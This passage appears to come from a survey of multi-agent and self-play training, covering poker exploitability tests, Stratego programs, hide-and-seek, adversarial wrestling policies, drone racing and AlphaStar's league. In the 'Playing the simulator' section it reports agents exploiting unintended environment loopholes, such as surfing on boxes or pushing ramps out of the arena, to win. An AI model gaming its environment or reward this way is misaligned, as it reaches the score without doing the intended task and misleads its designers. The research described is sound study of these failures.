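In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, and the competition version has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The leading programs in 2016 therefore ran variants of CFR on a much smaller version of the game, with similar hands grouped together and only a few bet sizes allowed. During play, they matched the real cards and bets to the closest equivalents in the smaller game. CFR's guarantee applied only to the smaller game.

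Lisý and Bowling wanted to know how much the programs could lose in the real game. They couldn't compute an exact best response, so they built a simple opponent called local best response. It starts by treating all of the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each action the program takes, it updates those odds using the program's probability of taking that action with each hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that either the program will fold at once or neither side will bet again. Local best response follows the rules of poker, so a perfect opponent would win at least as much on average.

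The table gives those winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, for different sets of bets available to the search. In the last two columns, the search only checked or called before the third of the four betting rounds, because it tended to bet too much too early.

| Program | Fold or call only | Fold, call, pot-sized bet or all-in | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
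| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program with no grouping of hands | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. All four competition programs would lose more than four times as much against a perfect opponent. Yet when the top three programs of 2016 played each other, none won a match by as much as 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot, which came second, beat Act1, which came third, but lost more to the search. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't tested because its developers couldn't supply it in time.

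Most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands. The search won heavily even when limited to pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' small games almost always include, so its success didn't depend on bets missing from those games.

The last program in the table treated every hand separately but allowed few bet sizes. With the same bet sizes, local best response lost 536 to it, although an exact best response would have won 90. An auditor who ran only that test might have concluded that the program was safe. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2,403.

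Two later programs, Libratus and DeepStack, defeated professionals at no-limit hold'em. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that both relied on CFR variants, with Libratus using CFR+ to work out the final stages of a hand. As with Polaris, these victories don't establish a limit on how much the programs could lose.

### More than two players

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player poker. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Pluribus got its initial "blueprint" strategy from a version of CFR that samples parts of the game rather than working through all of it. The algorithm still runs with six players, but the proof no longer applies, because one player's gain isn't a particular opponent's loss.

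With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from losing on average. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and if one of them differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a chip. If everyone chooses at random, each player's average is zero and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip a round. The other two may not have agreed to do this and may just share a habit. Pluribus's results against people are therefore evidence of how it does against similar players, but they don't limit how much it could lose to other groups.

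### Pulling the learner towards a reference policy

CFR stores numbers for every information set, which is impossible in a game like Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's type stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. A neural network can handle a game of this size, but averaging its policies over training means either storing every version or training another network that imitates the average with some error, so developers would rather have a latest version that doesn't cycle.

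One answer is to pull the learner towards a reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program changes the rewards. When a player chooses move *m*, it deducts η · log(π(*m*) / π_ref(*m*)) from that player's reward and adds the same amount to the opponent's. Here π is the player's current policy, π_ref is the reference policy and η sets the strength of the pull. With η at 0.2, a move that the player now makes twice as often as the reference does costs about 0.14.
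2. Both players learn in this altered game. The pull damps the cycling, so they settle on a fixed pair of policies.
3. That pair becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a two-choice game whose equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. The first reference plays heads 99.9% of the time. After one pass, one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Further passes bring both closer to 50%. For small games of this kind, the process provably reaches equilibrium.

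Averaging a network's weights takes less computation, although it isn't the same as averaging policies. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a real-time strategy game with plain self-play. A moving average of its weights consistently played better than the latest weights. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It was clearly better than the first, who still won about a quarter of their games.

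### DeepNash and Ataraxos

DeepNash learned to bluff without any human examples. In one game, it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak one were its strongest. The opponent sent a spy to capture the weak piece and lost the spy. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs.

DeepNash's makers describe it as converging to an approximate equilibrium, but they base that claim on its results. They have no exploitability figure because, they say, calculating a best response in Stratego is infeasible. Sokota and colleagues also question the Gravon games. Most top players had left the site by then, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration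 games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota and colleagues tested their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, more severely. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks, knowing that it wouldn't adapt to him. He earned extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

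Ataraxos also uses a reference policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random move for it. Early in training, the pull toward this policy is strong and the updates are large, and both shrink as training goes on. When the developers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became less random, it stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

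A similar problem appeared in the search that Ataraxos runs before each move. The search normally keeps its choices close to those of the trained network. Without that restriction, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it reached with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was finding moves that worked only against the network's quirks.

The match with Niemeijer is good evidence that a strong player can't easily find a weakness in 20 games. It doesn't rule out weaknesses that a trained opponent could find, like those in the Go program KataGo.

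### When plain self-play was harder to exploit

The choice of reference policy also matters. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compares three: a fixed policy; a snapshot of the learner, replaced at intervals, as in DeepNash; and a running average of the learner's past policies, which is the GARIP method. A fixed reference keeps pulling the learner away from equilibrium unless the pull fades. An outdated snapshot can pull the learner back toward a policy it has already improved on.

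In a simple coin-collecting game, 10 of 40 training runs ended in an easily exploited policy when training replaced the snapshot every 200 updates. None of 40 runs did with the running average at its usual setting, but the running average also failed when it moved too slowly. Across all the settings Savcı tried, the two methods' failure rates, 25% and 32%, were too close to tell apart.

Savcı also tested the methods on four board games, by freezing each finished policy and training a new opponent against it. The table shows how often that opponent won, so lower numbers are better:

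| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Animal Shogi, a version of shogi played on a 3×4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also beat the running-average player in 59% of their games and the snapshot player in 67%. Savcı attributes this to plain self-play not cycling in this game. Its exploitability fell steadily during training, whereas in Connect Four it stayed high. If there is no cycling to stop, the pull only hinders learning.

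The explanation fits the results, but Animal Shogi is the only game of its kind in the study. A designer also can't use the explanation to choose a method in advance, because the only way to find out whether plain self-play cycles is to run it and measure its exploitability. The opponents had limited training, so their win rates are minimums, like Lisý and Bowling's figures. The comparison in Hex is uninformative because every method produced a player that was easy to beat.

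### Taking away legal moves

CFR's guarantee also assumes that the rules stay the same. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied what happens when an adversary removes some of a player's legal actions. The adversary was a program that learned which action to remove in each situation, always leaving at least one. The player learned by self-play and didn't know about the adversary.

The largest test used an expanded version of Leduc poker, a simplified game with two betting rounds. The victim, a neural network, normally lost 0.09 chips a hand. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove. To check that the adversary wasn't just removing more actions, Kujur ran the smaller, original game with the same number of situations affected in both conditions. The victim lost 2.32 chips a hand to the adversary and 1.03 to random removal. It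 lost 1.71 to an adversary that couldn't see its private card.

More training didn't reduce the losses. In one experiment, a victim with those actions removed only after training lost 0.58 chips a hand, but one that kept training without them lost 2.65. A likely reason is that the opponent was also learning and adapted to the victim's reduced options. Victims trained from scratch without those actions lost 2.71, so much of the loss may be unavoidable for any player without them. Kujur doesn't calculate the equilibrium of the reduced game, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from poor learning instead.

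The games were small, and Kujur didn't attack CFR itself. Running CFR again on the reduced game would restore the guarantee, but the result it guaranteed could be much worse than before.

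## Hide-and-seek and simulated wrestling: unplanned skills and odd defeats

A poker player chooses from a short list of legal actions, but a policy in a physics simulator sets the forces that move a body, and it can use that body and the objects around it in any way the simulator allows. Nobody can list the possible strategies in advance or calculate an equilibrium, so researchers mostly find out what a policy has learned by watching it play and testing it with new opponents and tasks. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2019 and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

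### Wrestlers and penalty takers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in four two-player games. The bodies were a humanoid with 17 motorised joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. In Run to Goal, each player tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner. In Sumo, each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Players generally gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing.

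An untrained humanoid can't stand, so it would almost never win by accident and would have nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore added rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward, then gradually reduced these rewards to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. After that, the players trained on the outcome of the game.

The players learned skills they were not directly rewarded for. A blocker raised its hand to stop the runner, and the runner learned to duck. Sumo wrestlers knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the goalkeeper. However, the researchers did steer some of the behaviour by giving the goalkeeper 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because this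 made its play look more realistic.

When the researchers kept the early rewards throughout training, sumo wrestlers just stood and moved towards the centre, and kickers carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it. Players that had switched to the competitive reward clearly beat them.

The results also depended on which versions of an opponent a player trained against. If players met only the latest version, one of them pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. In humanoid sumo, policies that trained against versions from the later half of their opponents' history won 63% of games on average against policies trained in other ways, while those that trained against the latest version won 25%. In the card game Big 2, the latest version had been the better training opponent, so a designer can't assume that the same choice works in every game.

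Even when training included older opponents, long runs produced policies that did well against familiar opponents but badly against those from other runs. Training three policies together, each playing against the others, made the humanoids more robust but made little difference to the ants. Repeating the training with a different random starting point often changed the style of play.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

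In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Players could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96.

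After that, the hiders earned one point at each step if no seeker could see any of them, and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. A player that strayed too far outside the arena lost 10 points. Nothing rewarded a player for touching a box or a ramp, yet the teams went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Games played (approximate) | What made it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run and seekers chase | From the start | The reward for staying hidden or finding hiders |
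| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million | Seekers catch sight of hiders in the open |
| Seekers climb into forts using ramps | 100 million | Forts block the seekers' view |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million | Ramps defeat forts |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | The ramps are too far from the forts |
| Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Later | Surfing defeats forts |

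To surf, a seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and moves, and the box carries it to the fort. Even after the hiders learned to defend themselves by locking every box, their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to finish.

The network had 1.6 million weights. In the standard set-up, the agents reached the ramp defence after 132 million games, or 31.7 billion simulation steps, which took 34 hours.

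### Playing the simulator

Surfing worked because the designers had let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. The players found other unintended possibilities too. In early versions without outer walls, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*. The designers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer wall at a certain angle. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp.

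Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments. A flawed reward reinforces behavior the designer didn't want. In hide-and-seek, the reward described the intended goal well enough, but the simulated world allowed ways of reaching it that the designers hadn't considered. The score alone doesn't show this, because a hider gains as much by pushing a ramp out of the world as by locking it. The problem also occurs without competition. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid, trained to find varied ways of moving, that learned to slide on its hips with its feet off the ground.

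More recent work uses neural networks as simulators, training them on recordings to predict what happens next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested several such simulators of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. Policies trained in these simulators almost never fell in them. In the simulators built from a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators. The 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of what leads to one. They still predicted new recordings accurately, so checking prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

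One proposed remedy is adversarial training of the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats this training as a zero-sum game. One player looks for the policy π with the largest gap between its real value, *V*π(*M*), and its value in the simulator, *V*π(*M̂*). The other player adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. Training therefore focuses on errors that a policy could exploit, instead of treating all prediction errors alike.

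Simulator faults can also make a good policy look bad. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies often placed an object correctly in a container and the simulator then threw it out. The physics engine had calculated that the object overlapped the container's wall by about two centimetres when they weren't touching. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that checks every physics step for objects moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. After they repaired the fault, the ranking of five models in simulation followed their ranking on a real robot. A check like this targets physics errors, so it might miss surfing, which resulted from the designers' own rule for movement.

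### Which parts were foreseeable

It helps to separate three claims about hide-and-seek: that new skills would appear, which skills they would be, and when each would appear.

Baker and colleagues had good reason to expect some new skills to appear. Whenever one team finds a winning strategy, the other loses reward and can gain by countering it. But a counter may not exist. *Neural MMO* (2019), which describes a simulated world for many competing players, calls competition a "curriculum magnifier", meaning that it can only build on what the environment supports. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and used teams of one, training stopped producing new strategies after two, with hiders running away behind boxes. In the full arena, they expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy, but two more followed.

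Forts and climbing were roughly foreseeable because the designers had supplied movable boxes, locks and ramps. Surfing was harder to foresee, and OpenAI's post about the experiment, *Emergent Tool Use*, mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". Someone who thought carefully about the movement rule could have predicted surfing, but they would have had to know which of many harmless-looking rules to examine.

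A variant of the game shows that people can also predict the wrong skill. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who again couldn't move at first. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising", although walling in the seekers takes far fewer boxes than building the fort.

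The researchers could not have predicted from the experiment when a skill would appear. The waits before the second, third, fourth and fifth strategies were about 25, 75, 10 and 270 million games, and they depended on technical settings. The players reached the ramp defence with 64,000 short stretches of play in each training batch, but never with 16,000 or 8,000. They also failed to reach it on the same computing budget when the network that estimated future rewards during training received only the players' observations instead of information about the whole arena.

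Once the researchers had seen the sequence, they could predict it much better. They reported averages over three training runs and found the progression fairly robust as long as the arena varied from game to game. Results can be predictable from run to run in this way even if the first run surprises everyone.

### Taking the skills elsewhere

Bansal and colleagues tested whether sumo skills would carry over to a task without an opponent. They placed a trained wrestler in simulated wind and counted the steps until it fell or left the ring, up to a maximum of 500. In the weakest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a post about the same work, says that the walkers "would fall over immediately", which exaggerates the difference. Sumo training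 is already close to practice at staying upright when pushed, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek network further on each of five new tasks. They compared it with a network that had no useful prior training and with one that had first learned by earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better on three tasks: locking a hidden box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order it had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites.

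The hide-and-seek policy did slightly worse than the exploring network at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. In the remaining task, building a shelter around a cylinder, it reached the same final reward as the network trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though it had already been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. A policy from the first stage of hide-and-seek, before any use of tools, did about as well on the building tasks as later ones.

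The researchers suspect that the network's skills were too entangled with the original game to use separately. Smaller changes caused less trouble, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the game had more hiders (four to six) or more ramps (three or four) than in training. A designer could therefore predict their behaviour better in a slightly different game of hide-and-seek than in a new task that seemed to need the same skill.

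### Losing to an opponent on the ground

The wrestlers were much weaker against unfamiliar opponents than the earlier tests had suggested. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained each adversarial policy against one frozen victim. Attacks on image classifiers usually alter the picture directly, but an attacker in a shared world can normally affect what a victim sees only by moving. They wanted to know whether that was enough for an attack to work. Behzadan and Munir had already pitted autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games instead, because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task like driving.

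The victims were policies that Bansal and colleagues had released. These policies had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It had no access to the victim's weights and could only play against it.

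In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find the cause, the researchers hid the opponent from the runner. They replaced the part of its input that gives the opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often each blocker won:

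| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner couldn't see the adversary's position, it won 99% of the time. Hiding the normal blocker made the runner do worse, and hiding the adversary should have done the same if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way. The runner could still run well, so its reaction to the adversary's position must have caused the falls.

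Blockers that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent alone doesn't explain the runner's losses. Through training, the adversary had found particular positions to which the runner reacted badly, though the test doesn't show which features of those positions mattered. The runner's network activations were highly unusual when it faced the adversary, but they were almost as unusual against the random blocker, so a detector for unusual activations would also flag harmless opponents.

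The original rewards may partly explain this. Bansal and colleagues gave no reward to a blocker that stopped the runner but wasn't standing at the end, whereas Gleave and colleagues counted that as a win. Blockers in the original training therefore had a reason to stay on their feet, so the runner probably met few that lay down on purpose.

The results also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The normal runner usually beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the runner that can't see its opponent, that runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner. A ranking by skill would not have shown this cycle, even though the game sounds like one that the better athlete wins.

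The attack was less effective elsewhere. Falling over in sumo loses the game, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did much worse against ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with an ant's body can manipulate fewer numbers in the victim's input, though a four-legged victim is also harder to knock over.

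Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents helped, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, so retraining had at least forced them to make physical contact. Researchers later used adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs.

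### Boxing robots and racing drones

Competitive training has since moved from simulated bodies to real ones. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes humanoid robots that learn boxing movements from recordings of people and then tactics by fictitious self-play. During self-play, the policy chooses among learned movements instead of controlling each joint directly. A later version of *RoboStriker* claims that competitive training with direct joint control "inevitably" ends in physical collapse. Bansal and colleagues' simulated humanoids are a counterexample, although they needed the temporary rewards for standing and, unlike real robots, could not break.

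Restricting the movements also limits which skills can appear, so surprises are less likely. The later version argues that, under certain assumptions, self-play approaches an equilibrium within the set of movements the system can produce. That argument doesn't cover an opponent that moves in other ways, such as one that lies down in a contorted position.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones in simulation and then flew them in a hall without further training. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, and it lost points for crashes and sharp turns. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block, though none of these was explicitly rewarded. They also flew more cautiously after a rival had crashed. In one real race, the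 leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards progress towards the next gate. For drones trained that way, average speed on the real track differed from average speed in simulation by 0.76 metres a second, compared with 0.43 for the competitively trained drones, which also crashed less. This suggests that competition can improve transfer from simulation to reality, but the two methods used different rewards and different numbers of drones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition. Competitive training was more variable than training a single drone, though all three repetitions produced strong racers.

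New opponents were still a problem. One rival, trained with rewards for progress and overtaking, flew poorly outside the simulator and lost consistently to the others. Yet the competitively trained drone drew all three races against this rival, crashing twice when clearly ahead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that performance against new opponents is hard to predict. Three races are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but here a rival that hadn't been trained to exploit weaknesses only had to fly in a way the other drone hadn't encountered in training.

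## StarCraft II: training against a population of opponents

In plain self-play, a learner faces only opponents that resemble it, and the simulated wrestlers and racing drones often did badly against unfamiliar opponents. Population training trains the learner against many different opponents. Its best-known product is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

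In the standard game, two players each choose one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings. They gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. The players act at the same time, and each sees only what is near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

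### Why self-play forgets

Suppose a simplified version of the game has only three plans. An early attack beats a player who puts everything into economic growth, growth beats a player who spends heavily on defences, and defences stop an early attack. A learner that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the three plans, with each new version beating the one before it but losing to an older one.

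In rock-paper-scissors, returning to an old move takes no skill, but in StarCraft each plan takes long practice. Once the current opponent stops attacking early, defending against early attacks no longer earns any reward, and further training can overwrite that skill. The learner must then relearn it when early attacks return.

### Starting from human games

New strategies are also hard to discover through self-play in StarCraft. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games if it builds aircraft and uses them badly. Aircraft help only after thousands of well-chosen steps, which random experimentation is very unlikely to produce.

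DeepMind therefore started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and trained a network to predict the players' actions. Further training on 16,000 wins by much stronger players improved the network. Every agent in the league started from this supervised policy, and training penalised agents for moving away from it, much like the pull towards a reference policy in DeepNash. The main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for following the build order (the first 20 units and buildings made) of a player in a randomly chosen human game.

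### The league

The league had twelve learners. The program periodically saved frozen copies of them as additional opponents, and it had almost 900 of these copies after 44 days.

DeepMind wanted to use the **main agents**, one for each race. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen copies from the whole league. The other 15% were against older main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, so training tested directly for forgetting.

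**Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. When they won too rarely to learn much, they played against earlier versions of those agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the program saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the supervised policy.

**League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. They trained against all the frozen copies. Each time the program saved a copy of a league exploiter, it had a 25% chance of resetting that exploiter. No exploiter targeted them, so they could win with strategies that were easy to beat.

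An exploiter is similar to the adversarial policies that Gleave and colleagues trained against simulated wrestlers, but the league repeats the attack throughout training, resetting the exploiters each time.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Drawing evenly from 900 frozen copies would waste many games on weak opponents, and the learner would meet any one dangerous opponent only about once in 900 games, too rarely to learn much from it. AlphaStar instead chose frozen opponents according to its win rate against them. If the learner beats opponent *B* with probability *w*(*B*), the chance of choosing *B* is

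(1 − *w*(*B*))ᵖ / Σ (1 − *w*(*C*))ᵖ

where the sum runs over all the available opponents *C*. A larger power *p* concentrates more games on the hardest ones. An opponent that the learner always beats has a chance of zero. The table applies this rule, with a power of 2, to three opponents. It also shows an alternative that weights opponents by *w*(1 − *w*), which is largest for even matches.

| Learner's win rate | (1 − *w*)² | Chance of being chosen | *w*(1 − *w*) | Chance under the alternative |
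|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The first rule pushes the learner to improve its worst results rather than its average. But it can waste games on opponents that are far too strong, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used the other rule. This fits Pollack and Blair's finding in backgammon that learning is fastest when games are close.

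### Results on the ladder

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official online service that matches players of similar strength. AlphaStar saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The supervised policy alone was rated higher than 84% of ranked players. The final agents won 61 of their last 90 games, were rated higher than 99.8% of ranked players, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races.

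AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after AlphaStar lost its anonymity. Opponents therefore had little chance to study AlphaStar and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

The league's main exploiters did worse as training went on, even though the program kept restarting them, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 opponents kept out of training, each built to follow a particular human strategy. These results don't establish an upper limit on how often AlphaStar could lose.

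The final league contained about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so most trios of players include one, but that can't account for such a large gap. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones, while the exploiters supplied most of the variety.

### What the league and the human games contributed

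The researchers ran shorter versions of the training with parts removed, using one map and only Protoss players. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0. The next table compares ways of choosing opponents when the league contains only main agents. Its last column gives the policy's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

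| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half past versions by win rate | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained with plain self-play had nearly the best rating but forgot the most. Adding past versions as opponents reduced forgetting but barely changed the rating, so a designer who looked only at the rating would have missed most of the benefit.

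Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of games. With the same two additions, a measure of how hard the league was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Some of the test opponents came from a full league with exploiters, which may have favoured agents trained in a similar one.

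The human games made a much larger difference:

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the policy was rated well below the game's own "very easy" program, which scored 418. Longer training might have helped, but AlphaStar's success clearly did not come from self-play alone. The human games probably also made its style easier to predict, since training kept pulling it towards plans that people already used.

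Doubling the limit on how fast the agents could act made them weaker, lowering their rating from 1,540 to 1,411. The researchers suggest that the agents spent more effort on controlling individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

The main agents for the three races trained in the same league. The paper treats the races as independent experiments with consistent results, but that consistency is weak evidence about what a second league would have produced.

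### Response oracles

League training is related to a more general method, policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) set out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An "oracle" here is a training procedure that finds an approximate best response. The method repeats four steps:

1. Each player starts with a single policy that moves at random.
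2. The program plays the available policies against each other and records the average results in a table. The table defines a small game in which choosing a move means choosing a whole policy.
3. A rule called the meta-solver decides how often each policy in the table should appear as an opponent.
4. Each player trains a new policy against that mix and adds it to the table. The opponents stay fixed during this step, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training.

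The training method depends on how the meta-solver weights the policies. If it puts all the weight on the latest policy, the players best-respond to each other in turn and can cycle. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and weights taken from an equilibrium of the table give the double oracle method. AlphaStar's league differs mainly in giving different learners different targets.

Low exploitability within the table applies only to the policies already in it. The table also takes a lot of computation to fill. With two players and 100 policies each, it has 10,000 entries, and giving each player one more policy adds another 201. With *n* players and *k* policies each, it has *k*ⁿ entries.

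Recent work, such as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), tries to reduce how much play the method needs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies as code that people can understand. An auditor could then read a policy as well as test it, but couldn't tell from the code alone how the policy will fare against an opponent outside the population.

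### Games shaped like spinning tops

How large a population needs to be depends on how much of the game is skill and how much is cyclic. In 2019, David Balduzzi and colleagues described a purely cyclic example, the disc game. Each strategy is a point (*x*, *y*) in a circle of radius 1, and strategy 1 earns *y*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁*y*₂ against strategy 2. If the circle is a clock face, 12 o'clock beats 3, 3 beats 6, 6 beats 9, and 9 beats 12, so a learner can circle the clock forever without getting better.

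Most games that people play also reward skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, model the result of strategy *i* against strategy *j* as

*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ

where *S* is a strategy's skill and *m*ᵢⱼ is an advantage that applies only to this pairing. If *i* is less skilled by 0.1 but has a pairing advantage of 0.5, it wins by 0.4. Cycles therefore form mainly among strategies of similar skill. Czarnecki and colleagues expect many of these at middling levels, and few at the top or among strategies so bad that they lose to everything. If height represents skill and width the number of strategies caught in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top.

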